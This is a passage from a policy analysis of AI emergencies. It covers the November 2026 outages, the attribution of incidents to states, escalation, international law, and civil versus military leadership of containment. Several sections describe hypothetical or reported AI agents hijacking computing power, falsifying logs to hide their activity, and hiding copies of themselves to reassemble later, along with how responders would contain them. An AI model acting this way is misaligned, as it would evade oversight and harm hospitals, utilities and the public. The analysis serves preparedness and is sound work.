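### How sure officials were

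Officials differed in how confident they were that the November outages were not attacks. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin claimed "98% certainty", Protos reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of malicious actors. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more careful. He told a House committee on 18 November that, "based on what we know today", the outages were separate, came from maintenance and technical changes, and were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026).

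Mullin's figure is hard to interpret because it could refer to one outage or to all of them. If each of six outages independently had a 98% chance of not being an attack, the chance that none of them was an attack would be about 89%. Rubio's statement is weak for a different reason, which is that early in an investigation, a lack of evidence for an attack may only mean that nobody has looked very far.

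Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies that didn't know the cause could know it wasn't a cyberattack. The question is fair, but investigators can sometimes establish that an attack is very unlikely before they find the actual cause. The FAA's trouble started at sites where L3Harris had recently replaced equipment, which pointed strongly to an accident even while nobody could say which part was at fault. A company without a similar lead had much less reason to sound sure that it hadn't been attacked.

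### The patching explanation

In closed briefings, bank executives and the National Security Agency gave Congress a possible explanation for several outages. They said AI models were finding so many software flaws that organisations were rushing to install large numbers of fixes, sometimes on systems that could not handle them. This account comes from three unnamed sources cited in a Russian technology site's article, *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026). According to The Vanguard USA (2026), two unnamed people told the news site Nextgov that rapid patching with AI appeared to be behind most of the outages.

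The explanation best fits the National Security Agency's outage. AI had helped researchers find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On 21 October the FBI, CISA and the agency told organisations to fix them immediately, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Clayton said some of the agency's systems failed to restart as expected after patching.

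Rushed patching is a poor explanation for the air traffic failure, because the technician in Arkansas was replacing hardware. The Lithuanian report *Įsilaužta į JAV karinių oro pajėgų debesų kompiuterijos sistemą* (tv3.lt) says that officials thought AI-prompted patching was a likely cause there too, but neither Bedford's testimony nor Duffy's supports this. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI". When Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) appeared that week, officials had publicly tied only the National Security Agency's failure to AI, so rushed patching is a good explanation for that outage but mostly a guess for the others.

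Some experts still thought the outages might have a common cause. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, considered this very unlikely but would not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". Testing that claim requires knowing how often outages normally happen, and large organisations have them fairly often. Once people were worried, they also counted small failures they might otherwise have ignored, such as an hour's trouble on the National Weather Service's website.

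### Attacks in the same month

That same November, hackers reached an FBI database of criminal records and an internal network used by the CIA, and reportedly breached Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud computing platform, according to CBS News' *U.S. Air Force cloud platform breached by hackers, report says*. The Cloud One breach came to light during system upgrades, which shows that maintenance can expose a real attack as well as cause a failure that people mistake for one.

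Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, called the period "a mixture of attacks and outages" in an interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *FBI's former deputy cyber chief warns*. If she is right, officials need a separate finding for each incident, because a single explanation for the whole month would be wrong about some of them.

On 18 November, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asked Trump and Clayton to form a "red team" of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. Neither man appears to have announced such a team or published a result by early December. The idea was reasonable, since analysts tend to find what their superiors expect. But the team would have been testing Clayton's conclusion, so it would have needed to be independent of him.

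Mullin's smaller suggestion, that companies warn customers before taking systems offline for large software fixes, could also help. Investigators could then check a sudden failure against a list of planned work. This would become more useful if such failures continue, as Clayton said on 22 November that they would (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*).

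### What a provisional finding should state

Officials often have to say something before an investigation is complete. When they give a provisional finding, they should state how confident they are, which other causes remain possible, and what evidence would change their minds.

Officials should state their confidence in a specific claim. "We are 98% sure that no foreign state caused the router failure in Arkansas" is much clearer than "98% certainty this isn't a cyberattack". They should also rate their confidence separately for the traces, the operator, the sponsor and the intent. They might be nearly certain which servers the agents used, fairly sure who rented them, and unable to say why.

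When officials name the alternatives, a working theory is less likely to become accepted as fact. Clayton did well to say "based on what we know today," which made clear that the finding might change. His statement would have been more useful if he had also said what could change it, such as signs of tampering in the router logs. Some evidence may have to stay secret, but officials can usually say how much their confidence depends on it.

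At noon on the first day of the hospital and water case, a provisional finding might read:

> We are almost certain that the same agents caused the failures in both states. A hostile attack and autonomous misbehaviour are about equally likely, and an accident is possible but less likely. We do not know who rented the servers. Instructions from a person to disable the hospitals would point to an attack, while logs of agents choosing these targets without instructions would point to autonomous misbehaviour. The FBI has asked AI developers to search their logs by 6 p.m., and we will revise this finding then.

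With a finding like this, the FBI and CISA could continue their existing tasks under Directive 41. The president would have little basis yet for ordering a homeland defence mission against a foreign state. The president would also know that better evidence might arrive that evening.

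## How a wrong attribution could escalate between states

If officials wrongly blame a foreign state for an AI emergency, the mistake could lead to a conflict that neither government wants. This does not appear to have happened yet, so the evidence comes mostly from cyber incidents in which people directed the software.

### From suspicion to retaliation

Suppose that in the hospital and water case, the agents belong to an American company and are breaking into computers to get more processing power. Some of the rented servers are in a country whose government is hostile to the United States. By midday, intelligence analysts reasonably but wrongly suspect that government of being responsible.

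The president puts some forces on higher alert in case more attacks follow. The suspected state's leaders see ships leaving port and aircrews returning from leave. They know they did not attack any hospitals, so they may conclude that Washington is using the outages as a pretext.

American intelligence agencies now need to know what those leaders are planning, and the quickest way to find out may be to break into their networks. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) explains why this is dangerous. A state may break into another's networks purely to protect itself. For example, the National Security Agency got into computers used by Chinese military hackers and learned what they were targeting. But access that lets a spy copy files often also lets the spy damage the system later. States also have to prepare cyberattacks well in advance, so an intrusion in peacetime may be the first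 stage of one. A government that finds intruders in its air defence network can't easily tell whether they are there for defensive spying or to prepare an attack, and it has good reason to assume the worst.

The suspected state might then disable some American systems before it loses the chance. American officials would probably take this as proof that they had been right about the hospitals. Because the state really would have carried out the second attack, investigators would have good evidence of its hostile action, and few people would still be asking whether it was behind the first.

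### When retaliation is worth the risk

A simple rule shows how sure a government should be before it retaliates. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected state attacked, L_wrong the loss from retaliating against a state that didn't attack, and L_wait the loss from holding back when it did. If correct decisions cost nothing, retaliating has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_wrong and waiting has an expected loss of *p* × L_wait. Retaliation is therefore justified only if:

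*p* > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_wait)

With illustrative losses of 100 for wrong retaliation and 20 for waiting, the threshold for retaliating is 100/120, or about 83%. In the earlier calculation for the hospital and water case, the probability of an attack rose to 71% after a search of developers' logs found nothing, which is still below that threshold. The 71% covers attacks by anyone, including criminals. If officials thought there was a 60% chance that this state was behind any attack, the probability that it had attacked would be only about 43%.

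The threshold depends on losses that nobody can measure well. Doubling the estimated loss from waiting to 40 would lower the threshold to 71%, so an official who wanted to retaliate could largely justify doing so by making a pessimistic estimate of that loss.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting, which can be better even when officials are sure enough to retaliate. Suppose they are 90% sure, which is above the threshold, and retaliating at once has an expected loss of 10. Suppose also that new logs would settle the question by evening, and that waiting for them would cause a loss of 3 if there had been an attack. The expected loss from waiting is then only 2.7.

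Reversible measures need much less certainty. If blocking traffic from the suspected state's servers would do only 2 units of harm when the suspicion was wrong, and waiting would still do 20 when it was right, the threshold for blocking would be about 9% confidence in the suspicion.

Deterrence is the best argument for acting sooner. A state that gets away with one attack may try another, which makes waiting more harmful. But a government can often punish an attacker weeks later, and punishing the wrong state shows the real attacker that framing another state works. Retaliating against the right state can also cause harm, because that state may strike back. If that harm were 10, the threshold for retaliating would rise from 83% to about 91%.

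### Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer

In February 1998 intruders broke into US military computers as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of their traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, which made Iraq a plausible suspect. Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016) recounts that John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, warned President Bill Clinton that Iraq might be responsible. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, led instead to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had coached them. The FBI searched the teenagers' homes on 25 February, about three weeks after the Air Force noticed the intrusions.

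The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, so the case supports only the start of the pathway, by showing how easily a crisis can lead officials to suspect a particular state. It is weaker evidence that officials will show restraint, because the intruders did little damage and the government had less reason to hurry than it would if patients were dying.

The malicious software known as Olympic Destroyer was deliberately designed to mislead investigators. On 9 February 2018 it disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, taking down the Wi-Fi and the website people used to print tickets. Different early clues pointed to North Korea, China and Russia. The security company Kaspersky found that a hidden record of the tools used to build the program exactly matched earlier North Korean software. Its researchers then found that the program's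 code was inconsistent with this record, and concluded that somebody had forged the record.

About two weeks after the attack, US officials told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had tried to make it look like North Korea's work. The United States did not charge the Russian officers until October 2020. South Korea did not retaliate against the North, whose leader's sister attended the opening ceremony. Publicly accusing the North too quickly could have damaged a rare improvement in relations between the two countries.

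An AI agent that hides its activity could mislead investigators and accidentally implicate a foreign government, even if no state wanted it to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

### What experiments and wargames found

People seem less eager to retaliate after cyberattacks than after other attacks. *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2019) reports survey experiments in which members of the American public considered cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks with similar effects. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack, even if it did the same damage.

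Deaths may remove much of that reluctance. For *Cyberterrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel invented television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. In the hospital and water case, public pressure on the president might therefore grow sharply after the first deaths, when the investigation could still be in its early stages.

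Experts playing wargames were also cautious. Schneider reviewed six crisis games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun.

Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) later ran a larger game with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They varied whether a team could hack its opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Teams that feared for their own systems didn't rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that trusted their hacking tools were more dangerous, because they tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the opponent's nuclear forces. If real leaders behave similarly, false confidence in an attribution may be more dangerous than open doubt about it.

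None of these studies closely matches an AI emergency. The participants mostly responded to an attack that somebody had intended, whereas the president in the hospital and water case would not know whether there had been an attack. Players also know that their decisions won't kill anyone, and survey respondents don't have classified briefings or generals to advise them.

### Does the record of restraint apply to AI agents?

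Real cyber incidents have rarely led to military conflict. In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 pairs had used cyber operations against each other, and the operations were mostly limited. In an often-cited exception, Israel bombed a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said Hamas hackers were using, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire.

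Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan give reasons for this record in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). Getting into an important system takes time, the effects are hard to predict, and the damage is usually modest. A government that wants to hit back hard may have no suitable cyberattack ready. Cyber operations are also often secret, so the victim can choose not to respond without looking weak.

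These reasons are weaker for AI agents. Agents could find ways into many systems quickly, and nobody would have chosen to keep the damage modest. If hospitals lost their patient records, it would be front-page news, and the government couldn't quietly ignore it. Most importantly, part of the restraint in past incidents probably came from the attackers. A state's hackers can stop short of killing people because their government fears the response, but an agent that no person directs may have no such reason to stop.

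The record is still somewhat reassuring, because victims have also shown restraint and would still make their own decisions. The 2026 incidents add little evidence either way. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company and reached a portal belonging to Australia, a US ally, so neither incident showed how rivals would react.

### What the law requires before self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects resemble those of a conventional one. Deaths at several hospitals might well meet that standard, but the loss of patient records alone probably would not. Any response must also be necessary and proportionate.

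A state claiming self-defence has to prove who attacked it. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States argued that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American warship. The court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim of self-defence. It did not set a percentage for how certain a state must be, so the 83% threshold is a guide to prudence, not a legal test.

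It is less clear whether an armed attack has to be intentional. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought only the scale and effects mattered. On that view, a government's malfunctioning agent could commit an armed attack by accident. Force in response would still be hard to justify as necessary if that government was already shutting the agent down.

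A state can also respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally break its obligations to the other state. These might include disrupting a government network. The UN's International Law Commission explains that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if it takes them against the wrong government, it has itself broken the law.

The plea of necessity fits better when the cause is unknown because it doesn't require anybody to be at fault. A state can invoke it when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It might cover briefly disabling a rented server abroad if the owner could not be reached and the shutdown did not seriously harm another country's essential interests. The conditions are strict, and the plea does not permit a military strike.

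### When a state answers for a company's AI

Under the International Law Commission's *Articles on State Responsibility* (2001), a state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies and of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not automatically for everything a company on its territory does. The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly, requiring it to extend to the particular operation. Funding a company, regulating it or buying its models would not normally be enough.

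If a foreign intelligence service told a company to attack American hospitals, the service's government would be responsible. If the company's AI agents attacked the hospitals on their own, that government generally would not be responsible unless it later adopted their actions as its own. If the service itself was running the agents and lost control of them, its government would probably still be responsible, since states answer for their agencies even when officials exceed their orders. That rule was written with disobedient people in mind, though, so applying it to software is an interpretation.

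A state that didn't cause the harm may still have a duty to stop it. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about whether this binds them in cyberspace. A UN expert group made it a voluntary norm in 2015 and warned that tracing an operation to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. In the hospital and water case, American officials would therefore have good reason to tell the host government about the servers and ask for help before accusing it.

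### The US–China channel for AI incidents

A direct line between governments could interrupt escalation early. The United States and Russia agreed on one for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Moscow about election interference. But a line is useful only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

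The United States and China held their first dialogue under a new AI arrangement in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

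It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no published account seems to show that they met. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a December report in the South China Morning Post, calls the status of both the dialogue and the channel unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, also do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

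The summit produced a spoken understanding. Bessent said Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Even if both sides honour it, a person can still order retaliation based on a wrong attribution.

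Bessent has said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not published a definition of an incident. In a Chinese commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 expected the November talks to cover what each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't.

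Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, points out that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent if the developer hasn't reported it. Reporting is a serious gap on the American side, where in October the Super Intelligence Force was still only considering making it mandatory.

A warning also has to be believable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A simple denial would do little to reassure the other side, because a guilty government would also deny it. A message would be more convincing if it named the servers involved, included part of the developer's logs and reported that the developer had already cut the agents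 off. Governments may hesitate to share such details with a rival, so they would need to agree beforehand on what to send. The US official on the line would also need quick access to what the FBI and the developer knew, and nobody has said publicly how the Treasury-led talks would provide it.

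## What containment requires, and the case for and against a military lead

Containment means stopping an AI system from acting or spreading. Companies own most of the computers, networks and power supplies that AI systems depend on, so they would probably do most of the work, whoever led the response.

### Who can carry out each task

The difficulty of containment depends largely on where the model runs. An AI agent repeatedly queries a model to determine its next step. If the agents in the hospital and water case use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse their requests, and every agent stops at its next step. If the agents have their own copy of the model, the developer can't do this, and responders have to find every machine running a copy.

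The table lists the main tasks for civilian systems. No published framework appears to divide the work this way, so the last column is an inference from each body's equipment and powers. The armed forces would handle all these tasks on their own networks.

| Task | Who can do it | Military capability |
|---|---|---|
| Finding copies | Developers, cloud providers and network operators search their records; the FBI and CISA combine the results | Useful, since military intelligence may know of servers abroad |
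| Revoking credentials | Hospitals and utilities cancel passwords and keys; developers and cloud providers close accounts | Irrelevant |
| Stopping computing power | Cloud providers suspend servers; police can seize machines with a judge's approval | Usually irrelevant |
| Isolating networks | Hospitals, utilities and internet providers disconnect systems or block traffic; CISA can order federal civilian agencies to do so | Usually irrelevant |
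| Cutting electricity | Data centre operators and power companies | Occasionally useful, for example to supply generators to people who lose power |
| Acting on servers abroad | Foreign providers, police and governments | Necessary if they cannot or will not act |
| Restoring services | Hospitals, utilities and their suppliers, with help from CISA and the states | Useful for extra specialists and transport |

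Military capability is necessary for only one of these tasks, and only when the civil routes fail. This assumes that civilian operators still control their own equipment. Even if the agents locked a cloud company out of its data centre, technicians with a police escort could usually go in and disconnect the machines.

Some of the tasks have side effects. When a hospital cancels every password the agents might have stolen, its doctors are locked out until they get new ones. A power company that cut off a whole district to shut down a data centre might also cut off a hospital. Cutting the electricity also wouldn't be enough on its own, because data centres have batteries and diesel generators that someone would have to switch off as well.

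Stopping a rented server doesn't have to destroy the evidence on it, because the cloud company can often pause the server and save the contents of its memory. That would ease the likely dispute between the FBI and CISA over these servers, although investigators could no longer watch new instructions arrive.

### Circuit breakers and escalating measures

The 2026 framework by Gruetzemacher sorts both its circuit breakers for accidents and its escalating measures for AI systems that resist control into three classes:

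- Class 0 covers targeted steps that affect at most one data centre.
- Class 1 covers larger restrictions, such as shutting down a cloud region or part of the network.
- Class 2 covers widespread shutdowns of vital infrastructure, including power, which could harm billions of people.

A circuit breaker might limit how many decisions an AI system can make per minute, or disconnect it when traffic passes a set level. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Gruetzemacher argues that companies and governments could install such breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas escalating measures require "national security-level authorization frameworks". A civilian could give that authorisation, and the framework doesn't name a lead agency, so the requirement doesn't by itself support military command.

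Although the framework leaves out detection and verification, Gruetzemacher says the response should still work if responders do both badly. This is plausible for circuit breakers, which can trip whatever the cause. It is less plausible for escalating measures, because responders are supposed to keep each one in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Class 2 measures also require very high confidence before anyone uses them.

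It may be hard to tell which kind of incident is under way. In one of the framework's examples, many AI systems interact in a way that resembles deliberate resistance, although none of them intends to resist. The framework has no category for agents that are following a hostile state's orders, since those agents are not out of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and deception, which might help responders recognise an AI system that is working against people. Developers would probably be better placed than soldiers to spot these signs.

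Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would do. This is a useful check on overreaction, but responders should compare the damage a measure would do with the damage it would prevent, since they can't undo past damage. Suppose the agents do 4 units of harm an hour, and shutting down a cloud region would do 30. If narrower measures would stop the agents in five hours, the shutdown would prevent at most 20 units of harm and isn't worthwhile. If those measures would take ten hours, the shutdown could prevent up to 40 units and might be worthwhile.

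Containment can also stop the harm without ending the threat. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides pieces of itself on people's phones and computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once governments relax. Nobody has shown that a current system could do this, but simpler leftovers, such as a forgotten server or a stolen password, could also restart an incident. Whoever leads the response must therefore resist pressure to reconnect everything as soon as the harm stops.

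### How players responded without knowing the cause

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

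The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought doing both would be very hard. They also leaned toward more aggressive responses because they were uncertain about further attacks.

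The players still found some measures that made sense whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure. Both tasks fall mainly to civil agencies and companies, though the players also wanted to protect military command systems.

The exercises provide limited evidence about whether civilians or the military should lead. They did not compare the two arrangements, and about two thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials.

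### What preparedness studies recommend about leadership

None of the main studies appears to recommend a civil lead over a military one, or the reverse. The summary of the RAND study by Somani and colleagues recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures, and that governments coordinate better and consider mandatory incident reporting, but it does not name a lead agency.

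Stix and colleagues concentrate on prevention. They recommend limiting where people use AI systems, what those systems can access and what they are allowed to do. These limits would make containment easier, because responders would not have to lock an agent out of pump controls it never had access to. They also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but do not say what the plans should contain.

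Mengesha and colleagues come closest to an answer by recommending a lead institution for each class of crisis, but they do not say whether it should be civil or military. Their ratings suggest that coordinating a response and stopping an AI system are different skills. Mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most of their decision rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share. These ratings are as tentative as the rest of their pilot, but they support having one body coordinate the response and another shut down the AI system.

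### The case for a military lead

The best argument for a military lead is that the armed forces have planning staff, round-the-clock operations centres, and people who can work away from home for weeks, while CISA is short of staff. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes CISA as the national coordinator in a major cyberattack, so its staff shortage could lead to a disorganised response.

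But a civil agency can borrow military staff without giving up the lead. The armed forces also lack some of the AI expertise that the response would need most. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought this expertise was concentrated in private companies, so a general would have to ask the same developers for help as a CISA official would.

A military lead might also be faster. Under Directive 41, agencies that disagree must take the dispute to the White House, whereas a commander can decide. This helps inside the armed forces, but much of the delay would come from dealing with companies, such as cloud providers, that are outside the chain of command. Handing over the lead would also take time. If the new people needed two hours to learn what was happening, a military lead would have to save more than two hours elsewhere to be faster overall.

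Secure communications may matter if the agents have got into ordinary phone and email systems, a problem that players raised in one of the RAND exercises. The armed forces have separate networks for secret work, but these can also fail. The military could also lend its equipment to the civil agency in charge, if hospitals and developers could use it.

Of the arguments for a military lead, the military's reach abroad has the clearest support in the table of tasks. But the president could order Cyber Command to disable a foreign server while the FBI and CISA continued to lead the response at home. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests civil alternatives, such as a UN office that prepares protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. International organisations could activate these protocols without waiting for a new agreement between states. The protocols would help with willing governments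 but probably not with a hostile one.

A few extreme measures would require the armed forces. Gruetzemacher mentions that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics over a wide area, could have the effect of a Class 2 shutdown. He cites Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who has studied this idea, a global internet shutdown, and AI programs that hunt other AI systems. Such a pulse could cause enormous harm to civilians. The president would have to decide whether to use it no matter who led the response, so it is a poor reason to put a general in charge of civilian work such as restoring patient records.

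The players in the RAND exercises also worried that a hostile state might take advantage of the confusion. Deterring such a state is a military job, and commanders would have more time for it if someone else ran the recovery.

### The case against a military lead

The most serious objection to a military lead is the risk of escalation, since a foreign government may read it as preparation for retaliation. If the cause turned out to be a rogue AI agent, the United States might then need help from the state it had alarmed. Visible military control does sometimes deter a real attacker, as supporters of a military lead could argue, but the president can put forces on alert without giving them the lead at home, and even an alert carries some of the same risk.

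Secrecy could slow the response. A military headquarters may classify technical details that a small water utility needs to find the agents on its own network, and few utility staff have security clearances. The armed forces can publish such details, and US military and intelligence bodies do issue joint warnings with CISA, so the problem is more habit than ability. But in an emergency, someone would have to approve each release.

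Companies might also cooperate less if the military led. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Staff at an AI developer might object to giving customers' logs to a military command, and foreign customers might leave if the developer handed them over. The Maven protest is limited evidence, because helping hospitals recover is much less controversial than helping with drone warfare. Big cloud companies also have close ties with the Pentagon. In 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a contract worth up to $9 billion to provide it with cloud computing.

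Relying on military leadership would also weaken civil capacity over time. If the armed forces take over whenever CISA is short of staff, Congress has less reason to pay for a stronger CISA, and the agency gets less practice at leading. Borrowing troops on the first day makes sense because patients can't wait for CISA to recover, but that urgency is a weak reason to make military leadership the normal arrangement.

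The arguments for a military lead mostly show that the armed forces should be ready to help, while the arguments against it apply mainly to putting them in charge. The case for a military lead could become stronger if a foreign state were clearly attacking or if civil agencies could no longer direct anything.

### Operation Warp Speed as a joint model

Civilian and military officials can also share the lead. In May 2020 the United States set up Operation Warp Speed to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna was its chief operating officer. Health Secretary Alex Azar and Defense Secretary Mark Esper oversaw the project together.

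The division of work was fairly clear. Scientists and health officials chose which vaccines to support, while military staff helped with contracts, supplies and transport. The Food and Drug Administration, a civil regulator, still decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective enough to use. It authorised the first one in December 2020, about seven months after the project began. Earlier research and large advance payments to companies explain much of that speed, so the military's contribution is hard to judge.

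Distribution went less well at first. The government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. Perna apologised to the states for promising them more doses than they received. Military planners could get vaccines to the states, but pharmacies and local health departments had to give the injections, and many health departments were short of staff and money. An AI response could face a similar problem if soldiers delivered replacement computers to a hospital that had nobody free to install them.

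Warp Speed is only a partial model for an AI emergency. Everyone knew the threat was a virus, and the leaders had months to organise. Companies had commercial reasons to cooperate, because the government was buying their products. In an AI emergency, the government might ask a company to shut down its product and open its records, perhaps within an hour.

The useful part of the Warp Speed model is probably the split between civilian and military roles. In the hospital and water case, a civilian could decide which systems to isolate and reconnect, while a general arranged transport, specialists and equipment. Unlike Warp Speed, this arrangement would need one person with the final say, because two equal leaders might spend the first hour disagreeing about what to do with the servers.

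### Rules for handing the lead over and back

No published plan appears to set out a full set of rules for transferring the lead between civil and military bodies in an AI emergency. The five rules below are mostly inferences, although some draw on published proposals or existing doctrine.

**A finding of armed attack.** The Defense Department would take the lead only after the president found that a foreign state or group had carried out an armed attack, and stated how confident officials were. It would lead the defence against the attacker, while CISA continued to help hospitals and utilities recover. This arrangement is an inference from the existing division between homeland defence and support to civil authorities. Suspicion alone would not change the lead, but the armed forces might have to wait while a real attack continued. Until the finding, they could still defend their own networks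 and help civil agencies.

**Exhausted civil capacity.** US military doctrine already treats a shortage of civil capability as a reason to bring in the armed forces. Putting them in charge for that reason would be new, and risky while CISA is so short of staff. It would be better to send military help under a civil lead, and transfer the lead only if civil leaders could no longer direct the response, for example because the agents had disabled their communications.

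A time limit could end a military lead after, for example, 72 hours unless the president renewed it in writing and gave reasons. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a similar limit on combat abroad, generally requiring the president to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The 72-hour limit would apply only to who leads, so blocked servers could stay blocked after the lead returned to a civil agency. It would therefore be compatible with Gruetzemacher's proposal to keep escalating measures in place until responders have verified that the AI system is no longer a threat.

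The government could name one civilian to decide when to hand the lead to the military, which would go further than two existing proposals. Mengesha and colleagues propose naming a lead institution in advance and, where possible, the office within it. Gruetzemacher proposes that more severe measures require approval from more senior officials. The homeland security secretary might be a better choice than the secretary of defense, who is also a civilian but would be deciding whether to enlarge the defense department's own role. The president could overrule the named official, and a deputy would need authority to decide if that official could not be reached.

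The decision-maker would have to reconsider who leads whenever the most likely cause changed, or new evidence made the current explanation much less likely. This is also an inference, but the RAND exercises support it, because the players' preferred responses changed so much with the suspected cause. The review should have a deadline of an hour or two, since officials who have committed to one explanation may be slow to give it up.

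Suppose, in the hospital and water case, the president wrongly concludes by mid-afternoon that a foreign state has carried out an armed attack, and gives the Defense Department the lead in stopping it. At 6 p.m. a developer finds in its logs that its agents chose the hospitals without instructions, which lowers the estimated probability of an attack to about 2%. Under these rules, the homeland security secretary would have to review the decision that evening and would probably return the lead to the civil agencies. The military commander would give them a list of the servers already blocked, the copies found and any operations still running abroad, so that nobody reconnected a compromised server by mistake.

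## How US civil agencies obtain military help

A civil agency can lead the response to an AI emergency with borrowed military staff only if it can borrow them quickly. The main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3025.18, *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010, amended 2018). The help it covers is usually physical, such as the food, water, fuel, power and medical care that the armed forces supplied after Hurricane Maria and the California wildfires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A separate policy adds conditions for cyber incidents. No published policy appears to specifically cover AI emergencies, so a request for help with one would probably follow the cyber rules.

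### From request to final bill

The civil agency starts by sending a written request to the office of the Defense Department's executive secretary, with a promise to repay the cost. Only a civil authority, meaning an official or employee of a federal, state or local government, can make a request. A city water utility could ask for help itself, but a private hospital would need CISA or another government body to ask on its behalf.

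Defense officials then apply six tests.

| Test | What officials consider | In the hospital and water case |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Whether the help complies with the law | Restoring pump controls probably would, but searching a suspect's server might not |
| Lethality | Whether troops might use lethal force or face it | Very unlikely |
| Risk | Whether military personnel would be safe | Rarely a problem |
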